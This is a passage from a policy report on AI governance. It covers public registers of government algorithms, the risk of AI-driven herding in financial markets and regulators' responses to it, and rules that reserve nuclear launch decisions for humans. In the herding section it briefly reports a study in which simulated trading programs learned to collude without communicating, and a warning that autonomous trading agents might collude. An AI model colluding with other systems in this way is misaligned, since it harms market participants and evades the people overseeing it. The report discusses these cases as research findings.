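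Governments find it harder to regulate private companies than their own departments, though the EU and Quebec have done it. Companies can lobby against a law before it passes and, as in Colorado, keep lobbying until it takes effect. A Canadian department that dislikes the directive can complain internally, but it can't fund a campaign against it or threaten to relocate.

Companies probably resist partly because of cost. The directive costs the government little, but that is partly because the government has completed only about two dozen of the 106-question questionnaires in five years. If every federal tool that Redden found had needed an assessment, an expert review and trained staff, departments might have objected more strongly, and the Treasury Board would have had to decide whether to overrule them.

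## Requiring disclosure: public registers of government algorithms

Canada published some impact assessments, but outsiders could not tell which were missing, because there was no list of the systems departments used. An algorithm register should provide such a list. Since 2020 several governments have started registers, mostly without a law requiring anyone to fill them in.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

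Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first registers on 28 September 2020. Both used software from Saidot, a Finnish company, and at first contained a limited selection of applications, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020). *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) gives about eight examples. Helsinki listed chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about health and parking, and a system for managing the library's stock. Amsterdam listed software that monitored parking, sorted residents' complaints and ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation.

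The two cities had more than thirty AI projects under way at the time, so the registers probably covered well under half of them. That figure comes from Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), in *Public AI Registers*, a white paper that also set out what an entry should contain. For the parking system, an entry would cover roughly the following:

- why the city limits parking, how the software helps and whom it affects
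- which department is responsible, how to contact it and which suppliers are involved
- what data the system uses, how it processes them and how the city measures its performance
- how the city tests for unfair bias
- how staff can intervene, and what training they need to do so
- the main risks, and what the city has done about them

The part about staff describes what they can do but not how often they do it. For example, a reader could learn that an inspector may overrule the software, but not whether any inspector has done so.

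In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who study digital welfare states, called such registers "ethics theater" because a public list can make contested uses of AI look normal. Haataja and colleagues had claimed less in the white paper than its critics feared, writing that a register does not itself solve the harmful effects of algorithms but is "a needed foundation" for tackling them.

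### The Dutch register and the benefits scandal

The Dutch national register grew out of a childcare-benefit scandal. For years the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that many could not afford. One of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and gave no reasons to the officials who checked the high scores. The government resigned in January 2021. It later created the post of state secretary for digitalisation in response to the affair, and the first holder, Alexandra van Huffelen, planned a register so that people could seek redress if a public body used an algorithm unlawfully, according to Tweakers' *Nederlandse overheid wil met algoritmes armoede bestrijden*.

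The register had 109 entries when it opened in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). By June 2026 it had 1,450 entries, and 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Utrecht 45, while dozens of municipalities had joined without publishing any.

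Registration in the Netherlands is still largely voluntary. Members of parliament repeatedly pressed for faster progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. But in September 2025 the state secretary decided that it was too early for a legal duty and chose to rely on audits and agreements between public bodies instead (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The data-protection authority argued that voluntary registration had captured only some of the algorithms in use, and asked the next government to make it compulsory (Security.NL, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wil verplicht algoritmeregister voor publieke sector*).

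There is no penalty for leaving a system out. Police and justice bodies may also withhold information that would harm an investigation, though they must keep an internal record of such cases, according to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The justice minister pointed out in Tweakers' *Minister van Justitie* that the bodies had to do the work without extra money.

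The agency that now pays childcare benefits was among the slower to register its algorithms. In mid-2025 the finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer that the tax authority, customs and the ministry's own policy staff would finish that year, but the benefits agency would need until 2026.

### The UK: from voluntary standard to spending condition

In November 2021 the UK published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which consisted of a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a website for the completed records. The standard was voluntary, and very few public bodies used it. In February 2024 the government announced that departments would have to use it. In March 2024 the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's post *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) introduced a new repository that could hold many more records.

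The announcement had little immediate effect. *The Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a system since. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency body, that agreement in a meeting does not mean teams will submit their records immediately. Her team had to approach departments with a step-by-step plan.

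This seems to have worked reasonably well. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. There were 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial collection, later listed 136 records from 73 public bodies.

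The requirement applies to departments and to arm's-length public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Councils and police forces can take part voluntarily. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows a body to withhold details that would endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game the system.

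No statute requires any of this, but the UK has a sanction that the Dutch lack. Murray (2026) explained in *Government Departments*, a minister's reply to a parliamentary question, that a team asking for money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This is a sensible, low-effort way to enforce a policy inside government. It is less effective for tools that a department already owns or receives as updates to software it has already paid for. There is also no sign so far that anyone has lost funding for a missing record.

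The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, claims in *Working in the open* to have a full picture of how central government services use data and algorithms, because departments had published records for all their known tools by December 2025. But "known" covers only tools identified by March 2025, and the claim leaves out arm's-length bodies. Murray also acknowledged that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in government, so there is no complete count to check the 125 records against.

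### The United States and Canada

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. This register has the firmest legal basis of any that a national government keeps of its own systems. Agencies reported about 700 uses for 2023 and just over 2,100 for 2024. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs.

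The lists were often flawed even though the law required them. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Agencies are not fined for omissions, and the main consequence is embarrassment when an auditor or journalist notices.

Canada opened its federal register in November 2025 under government policy rather than a statute. The first version appears to have listed about 400 systems, many more than the roughly two dozen with published impact assessments. It also listed more than the 303 tools in Joanna Redden's independent count, though the two lists use different criteria and do not match entry for entry.

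Since February 2025, Australia has required its agencies to publish a general statement about how they use AI, which is less demanding than a register because they don't have to list their systems. Many of these statements were hard to find or contained little useful information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), a summary of research led from the University of Sydney.

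### How much the Dutch register covers

The number of entries in a register means little without the number of systems in use. There are three ways to estimate how many systems are in use in the Netherlands, and all of them have problems.

*Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the Dutch open-government campaign group Open State, gives the broadest estimate. It starts from a guess by the developers of a human-rights assessment for algorithms that an average public body has ten "impactful" algorithms. They put the figure at about five for a small municipality and 20 to 30 for an agency that carries out national policy. Across 1,600 public bodies, the average gives a total of 16,000. In December 2024 the register contained 286 impactful algorithms and 25 high-risk AI systems, together 1.9% of the estimated total.

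The register has since more than doubled in size. If the share of impactful and high-risk entries stayed at 51%, it held about 740 of them in June 2026, or 4.6% of the estimated 16,000. Coverage would be about 9% if the average body has only five such algorithms, and about 2% if it has twenty. On the generous assumption that the 1,100 or so bodies outside the register use no such algorithms, coverage would be 14%.

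The Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 central government bodies about their AI and found 433 systems, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the register, according to Tweakers' *Rekenkamer*. Only 120 of the 433 were in use, because the count included experiments and discontinued systems. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered about 18% of the systems in use.

The third approach uses a body's own inventory. By mid-2025 the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and dealt with 39 of them.

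| Method | Date | Registered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert guess for all public bodies | December 2024 | 311 | 16,000 | 1.9% |
| Same guess, newer register | June 2026 | about 740 | 16,000 | 4.6% |
| Audit survey, all AI systems | October 2024 | about 22 | 433 | 5% |
| Audit survey, systems in use | October 2024 | at most 22 | 120 | at most 18% |
| Tax authority's inventory | Mid-2025 | 39 | 84 | 46% |

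Register coverage of 2% to 15% seems plausible for the whole Dutch government in mid-2026. Coverage is much higher at bodies that have already made an inventory, which suggests that the main obstacle is often that organisations don't know which algorithms they have.

Purchasing records would give a better total, because the survey and the inventory both depend on officials recognising algorithms, which they may well fail to do. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that register entries were incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers were a blind spot. There seems to be no published count based on Dutch contracts.

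### The EU database

The EU AI Act creates a register that also covers private companies. A provider must enter a high-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring, in an EU database before putting it on the market. A public authority that uses such a system must register that use. Most entries will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see. A provider that fails to register a system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. The database will contain little before December 2027, when the postponed high-risk duties for listed uses start.

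The argument over the AI Omnibus concerned systems whose use is on the high-risk list but which their providers have decided are not high-risk, for instance because a system only translates documents for the recruiter who will assess them. The original Act required providers to register these systems anyway. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the entry. According to EDRi and its partners, providers no longer have to name the member states where the system is on the market or give their reasons for exempting themselves.

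Companies can reasonably say that a system with few duties should not need a long form, but the two deleted items would have helped in studying structural risk. The list of countries would have shown how far a product had spread, and the reasons would have let researchers see whether a whole industry was using the same argument to avoid human oversight. An authority can at least use the remaining information to find out whom to ask. EDRi and its partners argued that without any registration, even the authorities might not have known which providers had exempted themselves.

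### Who uses the registers

Supporters expected residents, journalists and researchers to read the entries and object to bad systems. There is very little evidence about whether they do. The Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated whether the UK records improve public understanding and trust, but its summary gives no results. It describes the method as an analysis of published records, which could show whether the records are clear but is unlikely to show whether anyone has read them.

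There also seems to be no documented case of a register entry leading a government to change or stop a system. The well-known Dutch systems ended for other reasons. A court ended SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020 after campaigners sued. Journalists' reporting led the student-finance agency to stop using a discriminatory fraud algorithm in 2023. Also in 2023, Amsterdam abandoned a model for screening welfare applications because its own pilot had shown bias.

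The lack of cases could partly reflect how registers work. An official who has to describe a tool's purpose and risks may notice that she can't, and drop the tool before anyone publishes an entry, which would leave no public trace. Haataja and colleagues expected registers to help civil servants manage their systems as well as inform the public, and the effect on civil servants is quite possibly the larger one. Someone would have to interview the officials to find out.

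The entries also give outside readers limited information. Open State found that Dutch bodies had ticked a box to report a data-protection assessment for 127 of the 610 entries in the register in December 2024 and a human-rights assessment for 15, but the register contained none of these assessments.

One well-documented use of registers is to push for more complete ones. Open State could show that the Dutch ministries had together published only 22 algorithms and that five of the fifteen had published none. Members of parliament have used the slow progress to get ministers to set deadlines.

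### What a register would need to record

Existing registers count systems, but the structural concern is how many decisions are made without a human. If one town registers ten chatbots that make no decisions and another registers a single system that settles 50,000 permit applications a year without human involvement, the first town looks ten times as automated by that count.

To show how much deciding has passed to machines, an entry would need at least:

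- how many decisions a year involve the system, and how many of those no human looks at
- how often staff depart from its output
- how many people made these decisions before, and how many do now
- the supplier and product, under a common name, so that readers can see if 200 towns rely on the same software
- the dates when the body started, significantly changed and stopped using it

Haataja and colleagues asked for suppliers to be listed, and the Canadian draft amendments of 2024 would have required departments to record overrides. But none of the registers described here seems to collect the full set.

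Software that selects files for checking would be the hardest to record properly. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) summarises a 2025 Dutch study of how public bodies use such tools. The bodies reported that an employee always examines a selected file before any decision with legal effects. This is reassuring about the selected files, but the software may in effect have decided that nobody needs to look at the rest, and a register field marked "human decides" would hide this.

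The bodies also reported that they do not keep or share the selections, and that their decisions do not mention that software chose the file. Deleting the selections is sensible because it protects people from carrying a "high risk" label for years. But an agency that also keeps no totals cannot say later how much of its attention the software directed. Yearly totals without names would solve most of this problem. The researchers also found that some bodies may not recognise that they have a risk-selection tool, so they would not know to register it.

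### Registers as a precondition

The best defence of registers is that other controls need them. An auditor can't draw a fair sample of systems without a list, a court can't hear a complaint about software that nobody knows exists, and a legislature can't reserve a type of decision for humans if it doesn't know who makes that decision now. On this view, it is unfair to judge a register by whether an entry ever stopped a system.

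This argument is right, but most of it supports an inventory, which need not be public. A supervisor could work from a confidential list, as it presumably would with the internal records of the Dutch police. The separate case for publication is that it lets outsiders notice what is missing, as they did when they worked out how little the Dutch register covers. But publication can go wrong if a government treats it as the whole remedy. The Dutch state secretary cited the register's growth and the plans for audits as reasons to do without a legal duty, and a year later the entries were still incomplete.

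The case for public registers is stronger where the law attaches a consequence to a missing entry. Under the AI Act, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database. This applies even if no reader of the database complains, and a provider that fails to register its system loses the authority as a customer.

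## Assigning the risk to an existing supervisor: AI herding in financial markets

A register can show that many organisations rely on the same software, but someone still has to decide whether that is dangerous. In finance, central banks and regulators already do this. They have staff, legal powers and a mandate to look for risks that no single firm causes, so they did not need a new law to take on AI herding, the risk that AI systems at many firms will make the same trades at once. International regulators raised the problem in 2017 but still have no direct way to measure it.

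### How shared software could make firms sell together

Suppose a central bank publishes a surprising statement about inflation. If a hundred fund managers read it, some will sell shares and others will buy. If they all give it to the same language model, they may get nearly the same advice. Different models can also give similar advice if they were trained on the same data or use the same news feed, and a false report in that feed could distort the advice from all of them. Shared objectives can also lead funds to trade alike. If every fund sets its system to sell once losses reach a certain limit, the first sales can push other funds past their limits, whatever models they use.

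An invented example illustrates the effect on prices. Each of 100 funds has a 10% chance of selling when bad news arrives, and each fund that sells lowers the price by 0.1%.

| | Price fall, nine times out of ten | Price fall, one time in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funds decide independently | About 1% | About 1% | 1% |
| 60 funds share a model | About 0.4% | About 6.4% | 1% |
| All 100 funds share a model | None | 10% | 1% |

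If the funds decide independently, about ten of them sell, and the price falls by more than 2% less than one time in a thousand. If 60 of them share a model, those 60 all sell or all hold. They sell one time in ten, along with about four of the other 40, and the price then falls by 6.4%.

The average fall is the same in each row, and most of the time the market with the shared model looks calmer. A supervisor who studied only ordinary days might conclude that AI had made the market safer.

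Forced sales can make the bad days worse. Suppose another 20 investors have borrowed money to buy the same shares, and their lenders make them sell if the price drops by more than 5%. These forced sales practically never happen when the funds are independent. When 60 funds share a model, they turn the 6.4% fall into an 8.4% fall.

The example leaves out buyers. In a real market, investors with other models or more patience may buy when prices look low, so the harm depends on how much money follows the same advice and how quickly others buy. The harm can occur even when the software works correctly. The risk is structural because selling may be sensible for each fund, and one fund switching to a different model would barely change the result.

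Herding is older than modern AI. On 19 October 1987 US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, partly because many institutions followed "portfolio insurance", a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes a milder recent case. Hedge funds with similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money cut their positions, which apparently helped push up the French government's borrowing costs but had little effect on other markets. The Bank does not blame AI. A supervisor therefore has to work out how much AI adds to the herding that already happens in markets.

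### From the 2017 warning to the 2025 survey

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, but its decisions do not bind them. In a November 2017 report on AI, it noted that correlated behaviour would be hard to monitor because some models are opaque and unpredictable. In November 2024 it listed market correlations among the main AI-related threats to financial stability. It warned that similar training data and model designs could produce similar outputs and worsen a crisis, and called on authorities to improve their monitoring.

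South Africa, which then held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, asked the FSB how authorities could do this. The FSB responded with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), for which it surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

Most of these authorities collected data on how widely firms used AI, but few collected any on AI-related correlations. Some of those that did only asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which shows what firms worry about rather than how their systems would behave. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. An annual survey might reveal a slow build-up of shared models, but it would not help during a sell-off.

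The FSB concluded that no direct indicator of AI-driven correlation was available. Such an indicator might measure how AI models interact, or come from stress tests. In the meantime, the FSB suggested three proxy indicators that authorities can collect instead.

**Firms using each model.** Authorities could count how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model or source of training data. This count is probably the easiest of the three to collect, but it wouldn't distinguish a bank that uses a model to draft emails from one that uses it to choose trades. Firms also describe their models inconsistently. A firm that buys a model and modifies it may report it as either "third-party" or "internally developed".

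**Statistical links between AI use and prices.** Researchers could test whether prices move more, or more closely together, where firms have adopted AI. The FSB cites a paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with ChatGPT outages. Outages are useful because they mostly happen for reasons unrelated to markets. The result suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect trading, but it doesn't show whether they trade in the same direction. As the example of the 100 funds shows, data from calm years could also be falsely reassuring. The FSB warns that causes are hard to establish here and that relationships may not hold when market conditions change.

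Authorities could find out how far AI systems trade, lend or allocate money without human intervention, and UK regulators now publish survey figures on this. The FSB reasons that human intervention might interrupt a wave of selling. But autonomy is different from similarity. Human managers could all sell together if they take advice from the same model, while autonomous systems with different strategies may trade against each other.

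Giving the systems of many firms the same hypothetical shock and comparing the orders they produce would be more informative. The Bank of England ran a broadly similar exercise in 2023 and 2024, in which about 50 financial firms reported how they would react to a market shock and then to one another's reactions. The exercise shows that a supervisor can get firms to take part in such a test, although it was not about AI.

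### Why supervisors know more about suppliers

According to the FSB, authorities have made the most progress in monitoring firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, often because they could use existing frameworks. Many already collected information on outsourcing and operational failures, so they could add questions about AI. Dependence on suppliers is also easier to observe than herding, because contracts identify suppliers and outages can be dated, but nobody records whether two firms sold for the same reason.

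The UK has some of the best public data on financial firms' reliance on AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), third parties had implemented 33% of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. Firms considered only about 16% of the third-party uses highly material. Even on suppliers, the FSB found little evidence that authorities had examined in depth how easily firms could replace them.

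These figures are relevant to herding because firms that buy the same model may get the same advice, and some authorities analyse supplier failure and herding together. But herding can happen even when a shared model works perfectly, so a bank that keeps a second model ready for outages has addressed only the risk of supplier failure.

### The Bank of England's programme

The Bank of England has probably published more about AI herding than any other national authority. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, published an assessment of AI that covered the core decisions of banks and insurers, trading in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The committee warned that firms with similar models and data might take similar positions in markets and amplify shocks. It also thought AI could reduce herding through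 better risk management and more personalised investment strategies, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. If the Bank found a problem, it would tend to tell the firms first and then regulators, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

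In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee wanted them to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock, and wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under direct supervision by the end of the year.

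Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). MPs published the letter on 16 April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden described years of surveys, guidance, roundtables and working groups. She also said the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when AI agents might herd and worsen a crisis.

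The MPs asked for a stress test, which would show whether particular firms could cope, whereas the Bank's simulations are meant to show under what conditions herding happens at all. That is a reasonable place to start, since a stress test needs a plausible scenario. Still, the committee had a point, because although the Bank had clearly been active, most of the work in Breeden's letter consisted of analysis and discussion. She wrote that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified" but did not name any finding that would justify action.

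### Project Logos and Breeden's June speech

The Bank is running its simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. By controlling the conditions, the researchers hope to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test interventions that might change this behaviour, according to a BIS summary of the project.

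The partners do not appear to have published any results. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and in late November Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described it as work in progress.

Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026). She noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. In her view, supervisors now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She also said that existing rules were not written for autonomous agents and that relying on a human in the loop for everything they do was probably unrealistic.

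Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. The speech was also a notable admission about human oversight, the main safeguard in the EU AI Act. The Act's oversight duty would do little about herding anyway, since ordinary trading software is not on its high-risk list and an overseer at one fund cannot see what other funds are about to do.

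By November the Bank's language was more urgent. On 12 November Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (how easily investors can find someone to trade with). According to the summary of the Bank's stability report, published two weeks later, recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. But the summary connects this mainly with cyber and operational risks and with firms' reliance on common providers.

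The Financial Policy Committee also considered agents that act for ordinary customers, according to Business Quarter. If millions of people let an agent move their savings to whichever bank seems safest or pays the most, a rumour could drain a bank's deposits before its managers or regulators could respond. The committee nevertheless judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited. It called for safeguards to increase with the agents' authority, but there is no sign of a new rule on herding. On the five-stage scale, the UK's monitoring of AI adoption is at the application stage because it uses a regular survey with published results. Its monitoring of correlation has not reached that stage because nobody has yet chosen a figure to collect.

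### Critical third parties

The UK has made more progress on suppliers. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA can then oversee the company directly. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury did not designate any companies for the next 18 months.

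The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must manage risks to the critical services they provide and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). The Treasury Committee welcomed the move but thought the government might later need to designate specific AI firms (Mondaq, *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). In November the Treasury designated five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

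The EU has a similar regime and had already designated 19 providers by July, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). UK regulators can supervise only the systemic services that a provider supplies to the financial sector, according to the same article.

BlackRock's addition is relevant to herding because it sells Aladdin, risk-management software that many other investors use. If a large share of the world's portfolios depend on similar risk calculations, their managers might receive the same signal to sell. But the UK regime is about whether a service keeps running, so software like Aladdin could meet every resilience rule even on a day when all its users sold the same bonds.

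### The withdrawn US rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to write a new rule instead. Gary Gensler, its chair from 2021 to January 2025, had warned that many firms might rely on the same underlying model or data and end up herding. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics for brokers and investment advisers. It would have required firms to check whether the technology they used in dealing with customers put the firm's interests ahead of the customers', and to eliminate or neutralise the effect if it did.

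For example, a trading app might learn that certain notifications make customers trade more often, which earns the broker money at the customers' expense. Under US law, a firm can often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC thought disclosure might not be enough when software adapts to each customer. Industry groups replied that the definition of the technology was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets, and that firms would give up useful tools to avoid the cost of compliance.

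In June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The measure never got beyond the proposal stage, and the SEC would have to issue a new proposal if it wanted such a rule.

Withdrawing the rule probably did little to weaken protection against herding. The rule covered each firm's relationship with its own customers, so a hundred brokers could all have removed their conflicts of interest and still recommended the same trades because they used the same model. As with the GDPR, a concern about the whole system had turned into protection for individuals. The broad definition also made the rule easy for the industry to attack. The Bank of England has met much less resistance, but so far it has asked firms for little more than information.

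### Evidence on the hazard

The FSB found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. This could mean that AI causes little herding or that few firms let it trade, and so far there is better evidence for the second explanation. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders said in November 2026 that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep people in trading jobs for some time. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but Breeden's account of current practice agrees with theirs. Software that only does research could still contribute to herding if enough people follow its advice.

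The most direct experiment is reassuring at first. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 experiment on professional traders, using language models in their place. Traders took turns choosing whether to buy an asset of unknown value, sell it or do nothing. Each received a private clue, with white suggesting a high value and blue a low one, and could see what earlier traders had done. The economists simulated 32 AI traders in groups of eight, using the average response of four models from 2024 and early 2025.

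In one version of the experiment, the price already reflected everything that could be learned from earlier trades, so traders did best by following their own clues. In another version, the price-setter believed the chance that earlier trades came from informed traders was only 14%, while the traders knew it was 95%. The price therefore adjusted too slowly, and copying the others could be profitable.

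The AI traders relied more on their own clues than the human professionals had, and followed the crowd less. This suggests that AI advice could prevent some bubbles that human imitation would cause. But the economists could get the models to herd when herding was profitable by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit, and a fund would presumably give its system a similar instruction.

The experiment also tests only one kind of herding, in which AI traders with different clues copy each other. Supervisors mainly worry that many firms will give the same news to the same model, and could then all sell without copying anyone. Averaging the answers of four models hides how similar one model's answers would be across a hundred firms. Project Logos might fill this gap if it varies how many of its artificial managers use the same model.

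In a less reassuring study, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs learned to collude without communicating, by trading less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Collusion is a different problem from herding, but both arise from the way several systems interact, so a check on one program would be unlikely to find it.

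In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund reported that exchange-traded funds managed with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. These funds were small, and frequent trading does not mean they traded in the same direction, so this is only a hint of what larger funds might do.

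AI herding is a credible risk because herding by people and simple programs has already caused crashes. How much AI adds to the risk is unknown, and may remain so until enough firms trade with it that a mistake would be expensive.

### Limits that do not require measuring AI

Supervisors could limit the damage without first solving the measurement problem. In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Circuit breakers, which US exchanges introduced after the 1987 crash, pause trading when prices fall by a set amount, regardless of who or what is selling. EU law already requires firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once, but this helps only if a firm realises in time that something is wrong.

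A pause gives people time to look for errors and buyers time to arrive, but it can also make selling worse. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after it had halted trading on two days and apparently encouraged investors to sell before the next halt. AI agents that anticipate a halt could sell ahead of it faster than people do.

Breeden also suggested that trading agents' objectives might take account of public policy. This would address herding earlier but is much harder to specify. A fund has a duty to its own investors, and an agent that kept falling shares to help stabilise the market could lose their money while competitors sold. Each fund would want the others to adopt such an agent first, so the idea would need a binding rule for all of them.

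## Reserving decisions for humans: nuclear launch, lethal force and court rulings

In a reserved decision domain, only humans may make the decisions, however well software could make them. This is a more direct measure than a circuit breaker, which can stop a market without anyone settling which trades people should make. France's 1978 rule on courts was an early example, and California's new law on firing comes close to one. Such rules appeal because they keep people involved in a decision even after software becomes cheaper or more accurate. Governments have tried them mainly for launching nuclear weapons, using lethal force and deciding court cases.

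### What a reservation has to specify

The principle "Humans must make the critical decisions" is too vague to apply. Suppose a legislature wants only humans to decide whether to take a child away from her parents. If the rule covers only removals, software can still choose which families a social worker visits. A child whose family isn't chosen then stays at home without any human having decided that she should.

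The legislature also has to choose which part of the decision to reserve for humans. Software could compile the family's file, recommend a removal, or issue the order itself. Most existing rules reserve only the final act, which is the easiest part to define and to keep in human hands. Reserving the recommendation as well would protect more of the social worker's judgement, but would make the software much less useful to the agency.

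If a decision is reserved for humans, someone has to check that a human really makes it, because an agency could program its system to put an official's name on every order. An auditor with access to the logs might discover this, but a foreign government trying to check a military system usually could not.

Time pressure causes the most trouble. If the software flags a child at 2 a.m. and no official answers the phone, either the order waits or it takes effect and someone reviews it in the morning. If it takes effect, software makes the most urgent decisions by itself. But legislators will find it hard to insist on waiting if someone might die because of the delay.

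### Nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge, in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" arguably extends the pledge to early warning, where faulty software could lead a president to order a launch even though the decision remains his.

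China has accepted a narrower version. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. China's official summary made the same point, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, although nuclear arms talks between the two governments had stalled. The statement leaves out "informing", so it would not rule out a system that interprets satellite data and recommends a launch.

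These declarations define no terms and provide for no inspections. Either government can abandon them without breaking a law, and Russia joined neither. They still have some value, because an official who opposes automating part of the launch process can cite her president's public promise.

Congress put similar language into section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025. The section, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, claimed that the measure ensures final authorisation stays under human control, but the section only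 states policy and contains no prohibition or penalty. Encode also called it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, although the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear strategy had already promised to keep a human in the loop.

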